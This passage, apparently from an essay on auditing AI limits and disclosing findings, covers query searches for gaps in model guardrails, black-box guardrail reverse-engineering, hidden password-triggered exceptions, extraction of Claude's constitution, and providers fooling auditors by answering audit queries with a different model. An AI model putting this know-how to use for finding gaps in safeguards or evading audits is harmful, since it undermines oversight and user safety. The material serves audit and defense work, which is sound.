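An auditor who only wants to bound the average failure rate needs about three times as many requests as an attacker who searches at random. The attacker's main advantage is over an auditor who wants to map the whole boundary, because the attacker can stop after one success and the auditor has to continue.

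The auditor's extra work depends on what they can assume about the limit. If they know that it fails only when certain details occur together, they can change each of the 20 details of a failing request in turn. The details whose change restores the limit make up the exception. Lowd and Meek prove that this method identifies any rule of that form exactly. Without such an assumption, there may be no more efficient method. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study audits that estimate whether a system treats two groups equally. They prove that if the system could have any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random selection, because the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others.

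That is a worst case, since real networks usually treat similar requests similarly. But auditors of flexible models should not expect to recover a whole boundary through queries alone. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more access than the ability to send queries. Access to training data and written instructions could suggest a pattern that shortens the remaining search.

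The pattern matters for repairs too. A developer who fixes one of the 1,024 failures leaves the attacker's search almost as easy as before.

Two results suggest that attackers don't need an auditor's help, at least to find gaps that ordinary queries can reveal. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that if a classifier can be learned efficiently, it can also be reverse engineered efficiently. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrails of commercial language models from the models' answers alone, for less than $85 in usage fees.

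Some gaps are much harder to find. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that lets through exactly two messages, one of which the attacker already knows. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. A single secret exception in a model, triggered by something like a password, would be just as hard to find. If an auditor discovers it in the training data and publishes it, attackers learn something they could not realistically have found by querying the model. Publishing recovered constraints is therefore most likely to help attackers when the auditor has privileged access, and these auditors need to be the most careful about what they publish.

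### Exploiting a limit that works

Some attackers want the limit to hold. Suppose the hospital robot stops whenever a person stands within a meter of it. Anyone can then hold up a delivery by standing in the corridor, and the more reliably the robot stops, the better this works. Unlike an attacker looking for a gap, this one benefits when an audit finds no failures.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze the same problem on roads, modeling it as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car stops reliably, so a pedestrian can step out in front of it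 if it has room to brake.

As an invented example, suppose that stepping out saves a pedestrian ten seconds, and that they would give up ten million seconds, or about four months, to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in a million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 with a human driver, the expected loss is 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If it is 1 in 10 million with a self-driving car, the expected loss is one second, so the pedestrian steps out.

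Millard-Ball told the mapping company HERE that the model is "certainly not a prediction" (*Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*). The model also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes one study that found people expected driverless cars to yield more readily and took more risks around them, and another that found no discernible difference in behavior.

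*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo self-driving cars in real traffic with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.6 meters for the Waymo cars and 9.6 meters for the others, and a difference remained between cars traveling at similar speeds. This result also has two possible explanations. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo car's caution, or they may have correctly judged that a small gap is less dangerous in front of a car that brakes reliably.

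Two details favor the second explanation. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9.1 percent) than in front of human-driven cars (14.4 percent). The median driver who cut in was also going 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind when that car was a Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when it was human-driven. Alhuraish and colleagues read this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to give way. But because the car cutting in was faster, the gap was growing at that moment.

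Secrecy would hardly prevent this kind of exploitation, because people can watch the cars stop. There is also no fault to repair. One proposed remedy is to make the car slightly less predictable. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small vehicle moving at no more than 0.2 meters per second. When the two were on course to meet, the vehicle decided partly at random whether to slow down. It went first in 43 percent of these conflicts. Soni and Fox did not report results for a vehicle that always yields, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the randomness helped.

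The vehicle also carried a safety operator, who made three emergency stops. All the participants involved said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They had found another constraint they could rely on, which was that the operator would stop the vehicle. If a vehicle occasionally refused to yield at ordinary traffic speeds, it could seriously injure someone, and shorter delays don't seem worth that risk. Millard-Ball suggests that city planners could change the surroundings instead, either by fencing off the road or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

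Knowing that a policy reliably obeys a limit doesn't always help an attacker. The self-driving car has to give way, like a driver in the game of chicken who loses by being known always to swerve. A model with a firm limit against helping to build weapons only has to refuse, so it is more like a driver who wins by being known never to swerve. Askell and colleagues argue that firm rules make a model harder to manipulate, and note that refusing is always compatible with Claude's hard constraints. Attackers who know that no argument will work also have less reason to try one.

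Askell and colleagues accept the drawbacks of such firmness for the sake of predictability. For example, they do not want Claude to undermine appropriate human oversight even if doing so would prevent a much more dangerous attack by someone else.

### Published rules and unpublished gaps

Attackers can already read many of the rules that developers want their models to follow. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in full in January 2026, including seven hard constraints. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the intended behavior helps people tell whether something a model does is deliberate or a mistake.

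Anthropic might not have been able to keep the rules secret anyway. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document about its values before Anthropic released it. Anthropic also gives its models narrower guidelines, such as how to recognize known kinds of manipulation, and may not publish all of them.

Information about where models depart from these rules is more sensitive. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can't cover every situation, and models may generalize from it in unintended ways. The lag should be short, because OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behavior no more than about three months ahead. The other three causes have no expected end date, so there will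 probably always be gaps to find.

Both companies disclose some of this information. Askell and colleagues promise openness about where Claude's behavior departs from Anthropic's intentions, and OpenAI has released a set of tests that compare its models' behavior with the Model Spec. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan also wants developers to report regularly on every behavior their documents cover and describe significant violations. Otherwise the public may trust models that don't follow their published rules, and a developer could answer criticism by changing the document but not the model.

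Chan also acknowledges that a list of the measurements a developer uses to monitor its model could help attackers undermine safety filters, and that pressure to report good results could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

### Full, delayed and restricted disclosure

Full publication lets outsiders repeat an auditor's tests, so they don't have to trust the auditor or the company. It also warns other developers whose models may have the same problem. The case for it is strongest when a limit harms users and revealing it doesn't help attackers. The political refusals that refusal discovery found in DeepSeek's model are an example, since readers benefit from knowing what the model withholds and nobody can use that knowledge to hurt anyone. But if the finding is a working way to obtain dangerous help, full publication gives it to attackers before the developer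 can respond.

Delaying publication gives the developer time to repair the gap, but the delay offers less protection the sooner attackers would find the gap themselves. If they have a 1 percent chance of finding it each day, they have a 26 percent chance of finding it within 30 days and a 60 percent chance within 90. The delay should therefore have a fixed limit, which also stops the developer from avoiding publicity by never finishing the repair. If the gap is dangerous and still open at the deadline, the auditor can announce its general subject and the missed deadline without giving a working example.

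Fixing a trained model is less certain than fixing a line of code, because more training may close one gap and open another. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't fix their copies, so attackers can still exploit the gap in those copies after a new version appears.

Restricted access, where auditors and regulators see the details and the public sees a summary, suits these cases better. Chan expects published documents to need more redactions than documents sent to, say, a government client. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers who sign it to submit their model specs to the EU's AI Office.

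The public then has to rely on the auditor, who may in turn rely on the company's honesty. Godinot and colleagues consider a company that changes its model after an audit but keeps its answers to the auditor's questions the same. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes a worse case, in which the company recognizes the auditor's questions and answers them with a different model. These threats are theoretical, but they give auditors a reason to keep some test questions secret from the company as well as from attackers.

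No single option suits every finding.

| Finding | Best disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| An average violation rate for a broad subject | Publish immediately |
| An unintended limit that harms only users | Publish immediately |
| A specific gap that the developer can repair | Tell the developer, then publish after the repair |
| A dangerous gap in a model that people have already downloaded | Give auditors and affected developers the details, and publish the general subject |
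| A working limit that people can exploit | Publish it with proposals for changing the surroundings |

### Limits on the number of queries

Developers can also slow attackers by limiting how many requests each customer may send. The table shows how a limit of 1,000 requests a day would affect searches like the spammer's and the kinds of audit described earlier.

| Task | Requests | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
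| Median spam-filter search, easiest setting | 9,000 | 9 |
| Median spam-filter search, hardest setting | 261,000 | 261 |
| Showing that a violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 |
| Testing ten candidate rules for the refund agent | 6,000 | 6 |
| Sending 313 requests 10,000 times each, as in the study of rare harmful replies | 3,130,000 | 3,130 |

The limit would slow the hardest search, but it would make studying rare replies impractical, because that would take 3,130 days, or more than eight years. It would also probably hinder researchers more than attackers. Thirty cooperating attackers could finish the 261-day search in nine days, and they may not care about the terms of service. A university researcher who follows the terms has to wait or ask for permission.

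Automatic bans for suspicious behavior have a similar problem. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker's queries can reveal what the attacker wants. An auditor trying to locate a limit sends much the same queries, so a system that catches careful attackers will probably catch careful auditors too.

It would be better to keep the ordinary limit for most customers and give vetted researchers a higher one, with a promise not to ban them for testing. However, the company would then know which requests came from auditors and could treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), which deals with fairness audits, suggests a way to check for this. The auditor obtains some answers independently, for example through the company's public service, and looks for differences.

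In the simplest case, the arithmetic is the same as for clean trials in the first section. If the company has altered 1 percent of its answers, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one, and 50 checks have about a 40 percent chance. A language model's replies vary anyway, so a single difference proves little, and the auditor should repeat each check. Running 300 checks three times takes 900 requests, which an ordinary account could send in a day.
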